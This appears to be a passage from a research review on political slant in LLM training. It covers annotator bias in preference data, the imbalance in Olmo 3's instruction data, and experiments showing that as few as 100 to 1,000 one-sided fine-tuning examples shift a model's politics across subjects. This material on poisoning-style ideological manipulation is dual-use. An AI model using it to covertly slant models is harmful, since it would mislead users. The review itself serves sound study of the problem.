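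A model that learns the habits of particular writers may do worse on other people's questions. When the team tested OpenBookQA models on questions by people whose work they had left out of the training data, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. To check whether those people had simply written harder questions, the team moved a small part of each prolific writer's examples from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not happen if the questions were merely hard. It hardly changed for MNLI, so the gaps there were mostly due to difficulty.

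The contrast with MNLI suggests that a large dataset written by many people is less exposed to any one annotator's bias. But a large instruction dataset may contain only a few hundred answers on a given political subject. A person who writes a quarter of the answers on abortion supplies a quarter of the text the model learns to imitate on that subject, or more if their answers are longer than average.

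### Do ratings follow the rater's politics?

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, aiming for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants rated one model's answers to requests about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness.

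Conservatives rated the answers 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. These percentages are probably differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in points on the scale, because the team used a regression that estimates those odds while holding the other characteristics constant.

Politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping. The result for emotional awareness was the weakest of the team's seven significant effects in 20 comparisons, and one false positive among that many would be unsurprising. The evidence for sensitivity is stronger. The team then trained separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, and those trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness. The raters' politics therefore affected how the models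 addressed people, but this experiment did not test whether it affected the models' positions.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) provides a more direct test by measuring how much people approve of models' answers on political issues. The default answers of OpenAI's GPT averaged 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. Gemini, Claude and Llama also scored higher among liberals, and only Grok did not. A mostly liberal group of raters would therefore give a developer less reason to change GPT's default answers than a mostly conservative one. The difference in scores doesn't prove that people simply reward agreement, because conservatives may have noticed real faults that liberals overlooked.

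Ratings also depend on the question raters are asked. When participants judged whether an answer was fair rather than whether they approved of it, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than one-sided ones. Many people can apparently recognise a balanced answer as fair even if they would have enjoyed a partisan one more.

Other research has found that annotators' backgrounds have little or no effect. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters made about 23,000 judgements about which of two actions was preferable in a given situation, with ten people judging each. Raters from the different demographic groups recorded chose actions that expressed a particular trait at similar rates. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) lists several studies in which background affected how people labelled hate speech, sentiment or ideology, but its own analysis found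 no relevant association. The findings probably differ partly because the subjects do, since a rater's politics can affect a rating only if the answer touches on something that divides political groups.

### What happens when the annotators share a lean

Adding a term for the annotator to the preference formula makes it possible to calculate what a lean does to the data:

$$P_j(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b) + \beta_j d\big)$$

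Here j is the annotator, and β_j is that person's lean towards a particular position. The value of d is 1 if only answer a favours the position, −1 if only answer b does, and 0 if both or neither do. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses an equivalent term to correct preference data.

Take two equally good answers, of which only a favours the position, and annotators with a lean of 0.5. The rewards cancel and leave σ(0.5), so a wins 62% of the comparisons. A developer who collects n labels will measure this share with a standard error, the typical size of the random deviation, of

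$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{n}}$$

This comes to about 5 percentage points for 100 labels and about 0.5 for 10,000. With 100 labels, the developer might still attribute a result of 62% partly to luck. With 10,000, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but the shared bias is as large as before, and the standard formula, which has no β, treats the whole preference as a difference in quality.

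The 62% is exact only if every annotator has the same lean. The share is about 61% if leans vary around a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the spread that Ferrara and colleagues gave their simulated annotators.

The same arithmetic shows why the number of annotators matters. Suppose potential annotators have no lean on average, but individuals vary by the same 0.8. The average lean of five people chosen at random will typically be off by 0.8/√5, or 0.36, which is enough to give one side 59% of the votes. For 380 people who contribute equally, it will typically be off by 0.04, which gives one side 51%. Collecting more labels from the same five people does not reduce this error, but recruiting more people does, unless they come from a group that itself leans one way.

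Careless annotators who choose answers at random add no slant of their own, but they weaken whatever preference the other annotators have. One contractor quoted by International Business Times Australia admitted to sometimes choosing at random. If a fifth of all labels were random, the 62% would fall to about 60%.

A modest majority in the labels can become a very large one in the model's answers. DPO has a setting, called λ here, that determines how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Ferrara and colleagues show that if training treats a lean of c as part of the reward, the odds of the favoured answer are multiplied by

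$$e^{c/\lambda}$$

With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, that factor is about 148. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the favoured one more than 99% of the time. This is the theoretical endpoint, and training may stop well before it.

The team signed answers with first names that signal a gender and an ethnicity. Their simulated annotators had a mean lean of about 1.0 towards certain names, enough for answers with those names to win a little over 70% of comparisons between equally good answers. After DPO, the model's probability of choosing the favoured kind of name had risen from 0.5 to 0.96. Real annotators produced the same kind of effect with longer answers and with Markdown formatting. The team didn't test political positions, but the formula doesn't distinguish a political lean from a liking for long answers.

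### Language models as annotators

In the formula, a language model that rates answers is one annotator with one β. Opposite leans among human annotators can partly cancel, but a single model's labels all share the same lean, so collecting more of them doesn't cancel it. When Qwen3 32B scored open-ended chat answers for Olmo 3, any lean in Qwen applied to all of those scores.

The slant in a model's ratings may depend on how the developer phrases the request. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) compared the articles that models preferred with the ones they rated as least biased. Cohere's Command R+ generally chose the same articles in both cases. For Qwen and Mistral, the two choices differed more. A developer who asks such a model which text is better may therefore get a different answer from one who asks which is less biased. The researchers did not train another model on these choices,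 so the experiment doesn't show how much of the slant a new model would acquire.

An unintended bias should pass from one model to another in the same way as the planted bias that Chaudhari and colleagues studied. If a developer trains a new model on GPT's answers about political issues, the new model is likely to learn to write answers that liberals approve of more than conservatives do.

Model-written labels can also enter data that a developer has paid people to produce. International Business Times Australia reports that contractors on OpenAI projects lost their work for using AI to rate answers, and that one worker described this as happening "all the time". The rules forbid using AI this way, but they also bar reviewers from using detection software, because it is unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge by overall patterns, such as repeated phrases and unusually fast work. Some of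 these labels presumably get through, and the developer then doesn't know which model wrote them or how that model is slanted.

### Disagreement that is not error

Calling β_j a bias assumes that its proper value is zero, which can't be established from the ratings. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, as long as annotators' assignments overlap sufficiently, the votes can be used to determine how much more one person leans than another, but not how far the group leans as a whole. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 annotators preferred answer a, a gap of 0.85. Answer a may have been better by 0.85, or it may have been better by 0.35 and the annotators leaned toward it by 0.5. Both explanations predict the same votes, and the team describes the choice of a neutral point as a normative decision, one about values.

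Many researchers would also object to treating annotators' differences as a fault. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment, the view that people fundamentally differ in their opinions and values and that developers should take this into account. Machine learning has traditionally assumed that each question has a single correct answer. On the pluralist view, a split of 62 to 38 accurately reflects the annotators' views, and it would be a mistake to train a model that gives the majority's answer 99% of the time.

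Groups may also rate answers differently because they know different things. When women rate answers about gender as more toxic than men do, they may recognise insults that men miss. A doctor who disagrees with nine other raters about a medical answer may be the only one who is right, and in that case averaging the ratings would discard the most useful one.

People with the same politics also disagree in their ratings. In the data of Ali and colleagues, raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. The team measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A person's politics is therefore a poor guide to how they will rate a particular answer, even where the two groups differ on average.

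A preference for answers signed with a certain kind of name is easy to classify as a bias, because the name has no bearing on the quality of the answer. Political preferences are harder to classify. One annotator may favour an answer on gun laws that begins with child deaths, while another favours one that begins with the right to self-defence, and both may have thought carefully about which facts matter most.

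## How politically slanted are real instruction datasets, and does the slant explain the models?

Left-leaning examples far outnumber right-leaning ones in the instruction data that researchers have been able to inspect, and models trained on that data also lean left. Researchers still disagree about whether the examples cause the lean, because these models had already trained on a much larger body of text that leans the same way.

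### How far do the models lean?

Early work mostly attributed models' political slant to pretraining. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues found language models in all four quadrants of the political compass, a chart with one axis for economic views and another for social ones. They suggested that newer models had absorbed the more liberal outlook of the web, while older ones had learned more from books. Human feedback, they added, might also have played a part from GPT-3 onwards. According to Bladon and Bent's *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026), Santurkar and colleagues (2023) similarly found that models' answers to opinion surveys correlated with the demographic profile of people over-represented in web text.

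Recent commercial models mostly lean left too. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports economically left and socially libertarian scores for all eight models it covers, from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scores models in role-played conversations from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven of its eight models scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this could have been chance.

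The size of the lean depends on what researchers ask. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had models answer 46 policy questions from a large American election survey as if they were voters. All 41 models in that comparison were on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was more liberal than the average strong Democrat, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to the average weak Democrat. When the team asked models to vote on bills as members of Congress, the models' positions covered nearly the whole distance between the two parties, and GPT-5.4 was among the most conservative.

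These companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't compare it with the models' answers. For that, researchers have to use open models.

### What the open data contains

Ceron and colleagues examined the pretraining data of three open model families: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. They chose families whose data hardly overlapped, so that shared files alone could not explain a political lean common to all three. Only Olmo 3 also had public instruction and preference data.

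The team drew a random sample of about 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from each of the others, but used all of the smaller preference dataset. They excluded code and mathematics collections and any text that wasn't in English. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the team used the left or right label. If one labelled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label. "Neutral" covered text with no political content and text that favoured neither side.

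| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Olmo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
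| Dolci Instruct DPO | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 97% of the instruction examples were neutral, but the political remainder was much more lopsided than the pretraining text, mainly because there were so few right-leaning examples. The share of left-leaning text was about two fifths lower in the instruction data than in Dolma 3, while the share of right-leaning text was more than four fifths lower.

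The instruction data for Olmo 3's predecessor, Olmo 2, also leans left. The team counted 2,863 left-leaning examples and 242 right-leaning ones, a ratio of almost 12 to 1.

Much of this material may have little to do with party politics. Frequent keywords in the politically engaged instruction examples include "stereotypes", "harmful", "respectful" and "inclusive". In counts the paper labels as Olmo 2's, 58% of the positions found in the instruction data concerned civil rights, minority protections and gender equality, with 1,466 examples in favour and 43 against. Some of these are probably safety examples, in which the response is a refusal to repeat a stereotype about a minority. A reader who doesn't count such refusals as political would put the political imbalance lower than 6 to 1.

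The labels also don't show which part of an example is slanted. The keywords include "user" and "assistant", which suggests that the classifiers read requests and answers together. A one-sided question from a user would then count as slanted data, although the training loss usually excludes user text. For preference data, the published count does not separate chosen answers from rejected ones. If both answers in a pair lean left, training on the pair does little to shift the model in either direction.

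The classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning text in validation, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows. The team also checked which news sites the politically slanted pretraining documents came from. Of the documents they could match to an outlet on their list, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list leaned left and the team counted only documents that the classifiers had already labelled left or right. They couldn't run this check on the instruction data, which has no source addresses.

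### Do the data and the answers match?

To compare the data with the models' behaviour, Ceron and colleagues measured positions on eight issues:

- environmental protection
- social welfare
- civil rights and minority protections ("liberal society")
- open foreign policy
- free-market economics
- restrictive financial policy, such as spending cuts
- restrictive migration policy
- law and order

They took 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They gave a model 72 versions of each statement, each version 30 times, and scored its position on each issue from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour).

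For the training data, another language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. With s documents in support and o opposed, the dataset's score is

$$S = \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

Ninety documents in support and ten opposed give a score of 0.8, however many neutral documents there are.

All six datasets leaned the same way on every issue, though only weakly on law and order. Olmo 3's instruction data contained significantly stronger positions than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues: welfare, foreign policy, the environment, liberal society and migration. The preference data did so on three.

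The models' positions followed a similar pattern. Across the eight issues, Olmo 3's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with its late pretraining data before instruction tuning, and 0.96 with its instruction data afterward. Falcon 2's answers had a correlation of 0.88 with its own pretraining data. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the team attributes to the many invalid answers it gave.

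### Pretraining or instruction data?

These results support two explanations of Olmo 3's lean. Instruction tuning may amplify it, since the instruction data is more lopsided and takes stronger positions on most issues. Alternatively, the lean may have been present before instruction tuning, since the base model (after pretraining only) matched its data almost as closely as the finished model did. Ceron and colleagues favour the second explanation but note that their correlations don't prove causation.

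The correlations can't distinguish between the two. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how large the scores are. Suppose a base model scores 0.1 on welfare, 0.2 on the environment and −0.1 on restricting migration, and instruction tuning multiplies each score by four. The answers become far more one-sided, but their correlation with any dataset stays the same. So even if the correlation barely changes, instruction tuning could have strongly amplified a lean that the model acquired in pretraining.

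A high correlation doesn't identify the responsible dataset either. The pretraining corpora resemble one another so closely that a model which matches one must also match the rest. For any three sets of scores x, y and z,

$$r_{xz} \ge r_{xy}\,r_{yz} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{xy}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}$$

The Olmo 3 base model's answers correlate at 0.92 with its main pretraining corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.956 with Falcon 2's. Olmo 3's answers must therefore correlate at 0.76 or more with Falcon 2's corpus, which Olmo 3's developers did not use.

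The estimates are also imprecise because they cover only eight issues. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.59 to 0.98 for the base model and from 0.80 to 0.99 after instruction tuning, so the increase may be due to chance.

Comparisons of models before and after this later training give stronger support to the first account. Aldahoul and colleagues gave their voter questions to both versions of three models. On the 2022 survey, the base versions of Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 were near the political centre, and Llama 3.1 70B was between weak and strong Democrats. All three finished versions were close to strong Democrats. Qwen moved 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7 points apart, and Llama moved 1.0. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found the same direction of change in three open model families, using questions from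 the World Values Survey and the Political Compass Test.

A base model that scores near the centre may still have a political lean, however, because it may not be answering the survey questions. Faulborn and colleagues made Llama 2 7B appear moderately left-wing or strongly right-wing by changing the sentence that introduced the survey statement. In Aldahoul and colleagues' tests, base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which averages out to the centre.

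The effect of instruction tuning looks smaller when researchers use a method better suited to base models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that "yes" and "no" were usually not among a base model's ten most likely next tokens, so it gives the model examples of answered survey questions. With this method, instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions for two Llama models and an Olmo model, though it reversed the direction on a few, such as stay-at-home parenting.

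Base models can produce partisan text. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) altered a model's internal activity along directions associated with particular political content. Strengthening a direction linked to progressive advocacy made the base model write progressive advocacy, and strengthening one linked to anti-Biden rhetoric made it dismissive of diversity programmes. The instruction-tuned version wrote balanced text in both cases, so later training can also hide political tendencies that a model acquired in pretraining.

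Weak measurement doesn't explain every difference. Bladon and Bent asked seven pairs of base and finished models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 put more than 99% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so it was responding to the question, and it showed no significant preference for or against China. The finished version favoured China with odds of about 18 to 1. This bias concerns countries rather than left and right, and the researchers accept that base models may have biases their test didn't bring out. Still, the result is good evidence that training after pretraining can produce a strong political preference.

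Even that wouldn't show that slanted examples were the cause. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to write like a careful, polite assistant. If pretraining text in that style tends to express left-leaning opinions, a model might move left after training on examples with no political content. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Studies of other tendencies in Olmo suggest that the effect of instruction tuning depends on the behaviour. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B on 4,442 prompts with many valid answers, such as naming a random butterfly, and looked for answers that it repeated most of the time. Repeated answers that stayed the same when the prompt was reworded occurred on 9.8% of prompts before instruction tuning and 10.8% after it, while those that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 25.0%. *Measuring the Assistant's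 Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that a preference for harmless options in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct hardly changed during instruction tuning and then jumped during preference training. It did not appear in the related reasoning model, whose preference data compared reasoning rather than conduct. Political lean could follow either pattern.

### The missing experiment

Training one base model on three versions of the same instruction data would distinguish between the two accounts. One version would keep the original mix, one would have equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning material, and one would have no political examples. If all three models leaned left to the same degree, the slant of the examples could not be the cause. If the balanced version removed most of the lean, the examples would be the main cause.

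The method of balancing would matter. Deleting left-leaning examples until the two sides were equal would discard about 84% of them, and with them most of the political material. Adding right-leaning examples would keep that material, but someone would have to write or find more than five new ones for each existing one. A careful study would try both methods and repeat each training run to measure chance variation. Olmo 3's base model and instruction data are public, so a research group could do this without repeating the expensive pretraining.

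*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes training different base models on the same instruction datasets and comparing their cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgement. The models' biases resembled those of other models with the same pretraining much more than those of models with the same instruction data. No published study appears to have run a comparable experiment on political lean, and Ceron and colleagues list the effect of modifying the training data as a question for future work. The result might be different for political lean, since the judgement errors don't depend on which side of a dispute the examples favour.

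Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, changed the political text while keeping everything else the same. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on articles about the same 52,304 subjects, taken from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. The Wikipedia copy accepted arguments from simulated left-wing users 13.1 percentage points more often than arguments from simulated right-wing users, while the Grokipedia copy accepted them 1.2 points less often. Political text can therefore change how a model treats the two sides. But encyclopedia articles are not instruction data, and a lean may have come from pretraining even if later training can reverse it.

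Even if Olmo 3's lean came from its instruction data, it would still be unclear how the data became slanted. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote many of the answers, so part of the slant may have come from GPT-4.1's own training, which outsiders can't inspect.

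## How little slanted data does it take to shift a model's politics?

Training on a hundred one-sided answers about gender changed what a small language model wrote about the economy, race and immigration. A thousand such answers still had a clear effect when mixed with 52,000 ordinary examples. Both results come from *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), which is still the main evidence on how much slanted data it takes to shift a model's politics in general. The slant in this study had no trigger and spread to subjects the training examples didn't cover, whereas the attacks on answers about Joe Biden targeted a single topic.

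### Two answers to every question

Chen and colleagues built IdeoINST, a dataset of about 6,000 requests for an opinion on six subjects in American politics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They began with survey questions from the Pew Research Center and had GPT-4 write more until each subject had at least 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each request.

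The researchers trained Meta's Llama-2-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on one subject and one political direction at a time, which produced 12 versions of each model. They trained each immigration version on about 1,000 requests about immigration. They left out any request that also touched on one of the other five subjects, then tested every version on all six.

GPT-4 labelled each answer left, right or neutral. With L, N and R for the numbers of left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning answers, the ideological bias score is

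$$S = \frac{R - L}{L + N + R}$$

A model's score is the number of right-leaning answers minus the number of left-leaning answers, divided by the total number of answers. It runs from −1, if every answer leans left, to +1, if every answer leans right. Suppose a model gives 60 left-leaning, 30 neutral and 10 right-leaning answers to 100 questions. Its score is (10 − 60)/100, or −0.5. If after training it gives 15 left-leaning, 15 neutral and 70 right-leaning answers, its score is +0.55. The shift is the difference between the two scores, 1.05, and the largest possible shift is 2.

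A model can score near zero without being neutral, because left-leaning and right-leaning answers cancel out. Before any slanted training, Llama-2-7B scored −0.02 on immigration, but only 1.9% of its answers were neutral, and the rest were split almost evenly between left and right. The score also counts a mildly conservative answer the same as an extreme one, so +0.9 means that nearly all the answers lean right, but not how far.

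### What a thousand examples did

The table shows the models' scores on the subject covered by their right-leaning training data. The second column gives the scores of the training answers themselves, calculated by applying the formula to GPT-4's labels.

| Subject | Right-leaning training answers | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 0.86 | −0.06 | 0.86 | −0.11 | 0.92 |
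| Economy and inequality | 0.88 | −0.66 | 0.88 | −0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gender and sexuality | 0.35 | −0.78 | 0.34 | −0.85 | 0.49 |
| Immigration | 0.87 | −0.02 | 0.88 | −0.29 | 0.87 |
| Race | 0.50 | −0.83 | 0.51 | −0.82 | 0.69 |
| Science | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.34 | −0.52 | 0.43 |

After both right-leaning and left-leaning training, Llama-2-7B scored within 0.02 of its training data on every subject. Its low scores on gender and science are therefore not evidence that it was harder to shift on those subjects. GPT-4 had labelled as neutral 49% of the supposedly right-leaning training answers on gender and 64% of those on science. GPT-3.5 ended up further right than its training data on five of the six subjects.

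The close match on the trained subject is weaker evidence than the results on the other five, because the test questions seem to have included the training questions and a model may simply repeat the answers it has learned. Right-leaning training on one subject moved GPT-3.5 by an average of 1.18 on the others, almost as far as on the trained subject (1.28). For Llama-2-7B the averages were 0.54 and 1.03, and the shift spread less regularly. After right-leaning training on immigration, its answers on guns moved 0.20 to the left.

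Training on left-leaning answers produced smaller shifts, mostly because the models had less room to move in that direction. Llama-2-7B started at −0.83 on race, so it could move left by at most 0.17. Training it on left-leaning answers about race moved it by 0.16.

### A hundred examples, or one in fifty

To find out how the amount of data matters, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or 1,000 answers about gender and tested it on three other subjects.

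| Tested on | Before training | 100 left-leaning | 1,000 left-leaning | 100 right-leaning | 1,000 right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | close to −1.0 | −0.94 | clear move right | 0.59 |
| Race | −0.83 | close to −1.0 | −0.95 | clear move right | 0.33 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | about −0.7 | −0.82 | almost no change | 0.22 |

The scores close to −1.0 show less of a shift than they appear to, since the model already leaned strongly left on those two subjects. Immigration is the better test because the model started out evenly split on it. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender turned that split into a strong left-leaning majority, while a hundred right-leaning ones had almost no effect.

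That contrast may partly reflect the quality of the examples. GPT-4 labeled about 98% of the gender answers meant to lean left as left-leaning. Of those meant to lean right, it labeled only 43% as right-leaning and 8% as left-leaning. The model therefore saw much less right-leaning text than the number of examples suggests. The smallest set the team tried had 100 examples, so fewer may be enough to move a model left.

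In real training, slanted examples make up a small part of a larger dataset. The team imitated this by mixing 1,000 slanted answers about gender with either all 52,000 pairs in the Alpaca dataset or 10,000 of them. Even in the larger mixture, where about one example in 50 was slanted, the model's politics shifted substantially.

*How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?* (Blumenthal, 2024), the University of Southern California's own account, says that as few as 100 examples could change a model's behaviour. In that experiment, the model was trained on those 100 examples alone. The diluted experiment used 1,000 slanted examples, and the team didn't test 100 among 52,000 ordinary ones, so neither result shows that 100 would be enough in a mix that size.

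In the experiments with triggers, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. For a general slant, the share seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues kept the number of slanted answers at 1,000 and changed only the amount of Alpaca data. They say the trend matched the one for dataset size, which implies that a higher share had a greater effect. But Alpaca is mostly not political, and nobody added honest or opposing answers about gender, which would probably counteract the slant more strongly.

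Whether the number or the share of slanted examples matters makes a large difference for a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, which has more than two million examples. If the number matters, 1,000 slanted answers might be enough, but if the share matters, it would take about 41,000 to match the mixture with 1,000 slanted examples among 53,000, or 1.9%. Olmo 3's instruction data may already contain a slant of that size. In Ceron and colleagues' count, its left-leaning share exceeds its right-leaning share by 1.9 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because every slanted answer in IdeoINST states an opinion and some of Olmo's probably don't, but it makes it harder to dismiss Olmo's political examples as too few to matter.

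### Why did Alpaca alone move the model left?

Llama-2-7B also moved left when the team trained it on Alpaca without any IdeoINST answers. Part of the leftward shift in the mixed experiments therefore came from Alpaca, and the right-leaning examples had to offset that effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that Alpaca contains some ideological content. That would fit Aldahoul and colleagues' conclusion that training after pretraining creates or greatly amplifies models' partisan lean.

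The political content of the training examples may not fully explain why a model's politics shift. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on eight datasets, four political and four not, and collected 2,693 sets of test results. Non-political data changed the models' scores about as often as political data did. On the test's social scale, for example, Llama 3's score changed significantly after non-political training on all four types of task, and after political training on three.

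This finding also makes it harder to use the Political Compass to show that slanted data shifted a model's politics, because training on any data could change the score. But Kamal's team used datasets about politics that didn't argue for one side. In the IdeoINST experiments, left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same requests moved the models in opposite directions, which a general side effect of training can't explain.

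### Can the scores be trusted?

GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also judged the results, so the scores might only reflect how GPT-4 classifies left and right. To check this, an American volunteer who knew the country's politics labelled 180 of the training answers. GPT-4's labels agreed well with the volunteer's for left-leaning answers (an F1 score of 0.92) and right-leaning ones (0.85), but poorly for neutral ones (0.42). Two more people then labelled answers, and the three annotators' agreement with GPT-4 was between 0.70 and 0.73 on Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The language models Llama-2-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet reached 0.82 and 0.68.

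GPT-4 can evidently recognise partisan answers. The boundary between neutral and partisan is much less certain, which affects the scores on gender and science most. The human annotators also checked answers from the training data, not from the trained models.

Another objection is that the models had merely picked up phrases that GPT-4 associates with one side. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the trained models the Political Compass's 62 human-written questions and had Claude 3 Sonnet judge the answers. The table gives each model's average shift across all its versions.

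| Model and direction of training | IdeoINST questions, judged by GPT-4 | Political Compass questions, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, right | 1.20 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, left | −0.33 | −0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B, right | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Llama-2-7B, left | −0.44 | −0.64 |

Every version moved in the intended direction, so the effect isn't just an artefact of GPT-4's judgement. But Llama-2-7B's shift to the right fell to about a quarter of what GPT-4 had measured on the original questions. The questions and the judge changed at the same time, so it isn't clear which caused the drop.

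The wording of the test may also have exaggerated the models' partisanship. The IdeoINST prompt asked for an answer with a distinct political leaning, whether left, right or neutral. Most users don't ask for one, so the scores are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would receive a partisan answer. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions to adopt various political personas. The instructions accounted for about 88% of the variation in the models' economic positions and 93% in their social ones, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. But the IdeoINST prompt didn't tell the models which side to take, so training must have caused the change in direction.

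With about 1,000 questions per subject, chance in the selection of questions has little effect on the scores, whose standard error is at most about 0.03. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs, and the team published only one score for each trained version.

The researchers note that they define left and right in American terms, and that they did not try to reproduce how poisoners or biased annotators would introduce slanted data. Their slanted examples all leaned the same way and came at the end of training, with no later stage that might have weakened the effect. The experiments are therefore probably a better guide to what a company could do with its own fine-tuned model than to what an outsider could do to someone else's.

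### Other models and finer distinctions

The paper lists studying only two models as a limitation, but its appendix covers several more. Right-leaning training shifted Alpaca-7B and Mistral-7B strongly to the right. When the training data was about the economy, they moved by 1.60 and 1.87 respectively on that subject. Left-leaning training had little effect on Mistral, which already scored about −0.95 on three subjects, and sometimes moved it slightly to the right. Oddly, right-leaning answers about guns moved Mistral by only 0.15 on guns but by 1.50 on the economy. The team also concludes in the appendix that larger models are easier to shift, but this rests on four models, and they had to assume that GPT-3.5 was the largest.

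In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda shifted Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B both left and right. They used instruction data from social media, with 9,000 right-leaning examples from Truth Social and 11,000 left-leaning ones from Reddit. They also made preference data, with 2,800 pairs of answers for the right and 2,300 for the left. Training on these pairs with DPO shifted the models too, so slanted preferences can have the same kind of effect as slanted answers. However, they didn't vary the amount of data, and apart from the Political Compass they tested the models with only five prompts, two of which were identical.

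Moving a model to a precise position is harder. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) divided American politics into five positions, from progressive left to conservative right. They defined a progressive as someone who wants to ban fossil fuels immediately, and someone on the more moderate left as wanting to phase them out over a decade. They trained three open models (Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) on thousands of examples for each position. Their data included answers from IdeoINST, so the study isn't a fully independent replication.

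Training separated distant positions better than neighbouring ones. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the average gap between the progressive and centrist versions was 7.38 points, compared with 2.44 when the team only told untrained models which position to take. The gap was about 1.0 point between the progressive and moderate left versions and 1.9 points between the two right-wing versions, and neither difference was statistically significant.

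Paschalides and colleagues also asked the models which of 1,000 bills in Congress they would co-sponsor and compared the answers with the records of real politicians. They count a model as well aligned if it is within one standard deviation of the politicians who hold its assigned position. Seven of the 15 trained versions met that standard, as did seven of the 15 untrained models that had only received instructions. The trained versions were only slightly closer on average, at 1.04 standard deviations from the politicians compared with 1.30. Slanted data seems to move a model to one side much more effectively than it gives the model the views of a particular faction.

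All of these models are now old. The best evidence from newer ones is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). It reports that training on one-sided answers about economics shifted GPT-4.1 on unrelated subjects, and that the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 and persisted when the slanted data was mixed with generic examples. The figures of 100 examples and one in 50 both come from a single 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and no published study appears to have repeated those tests on a leading model of 2026.

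## Why does slant on one subject spread to others?

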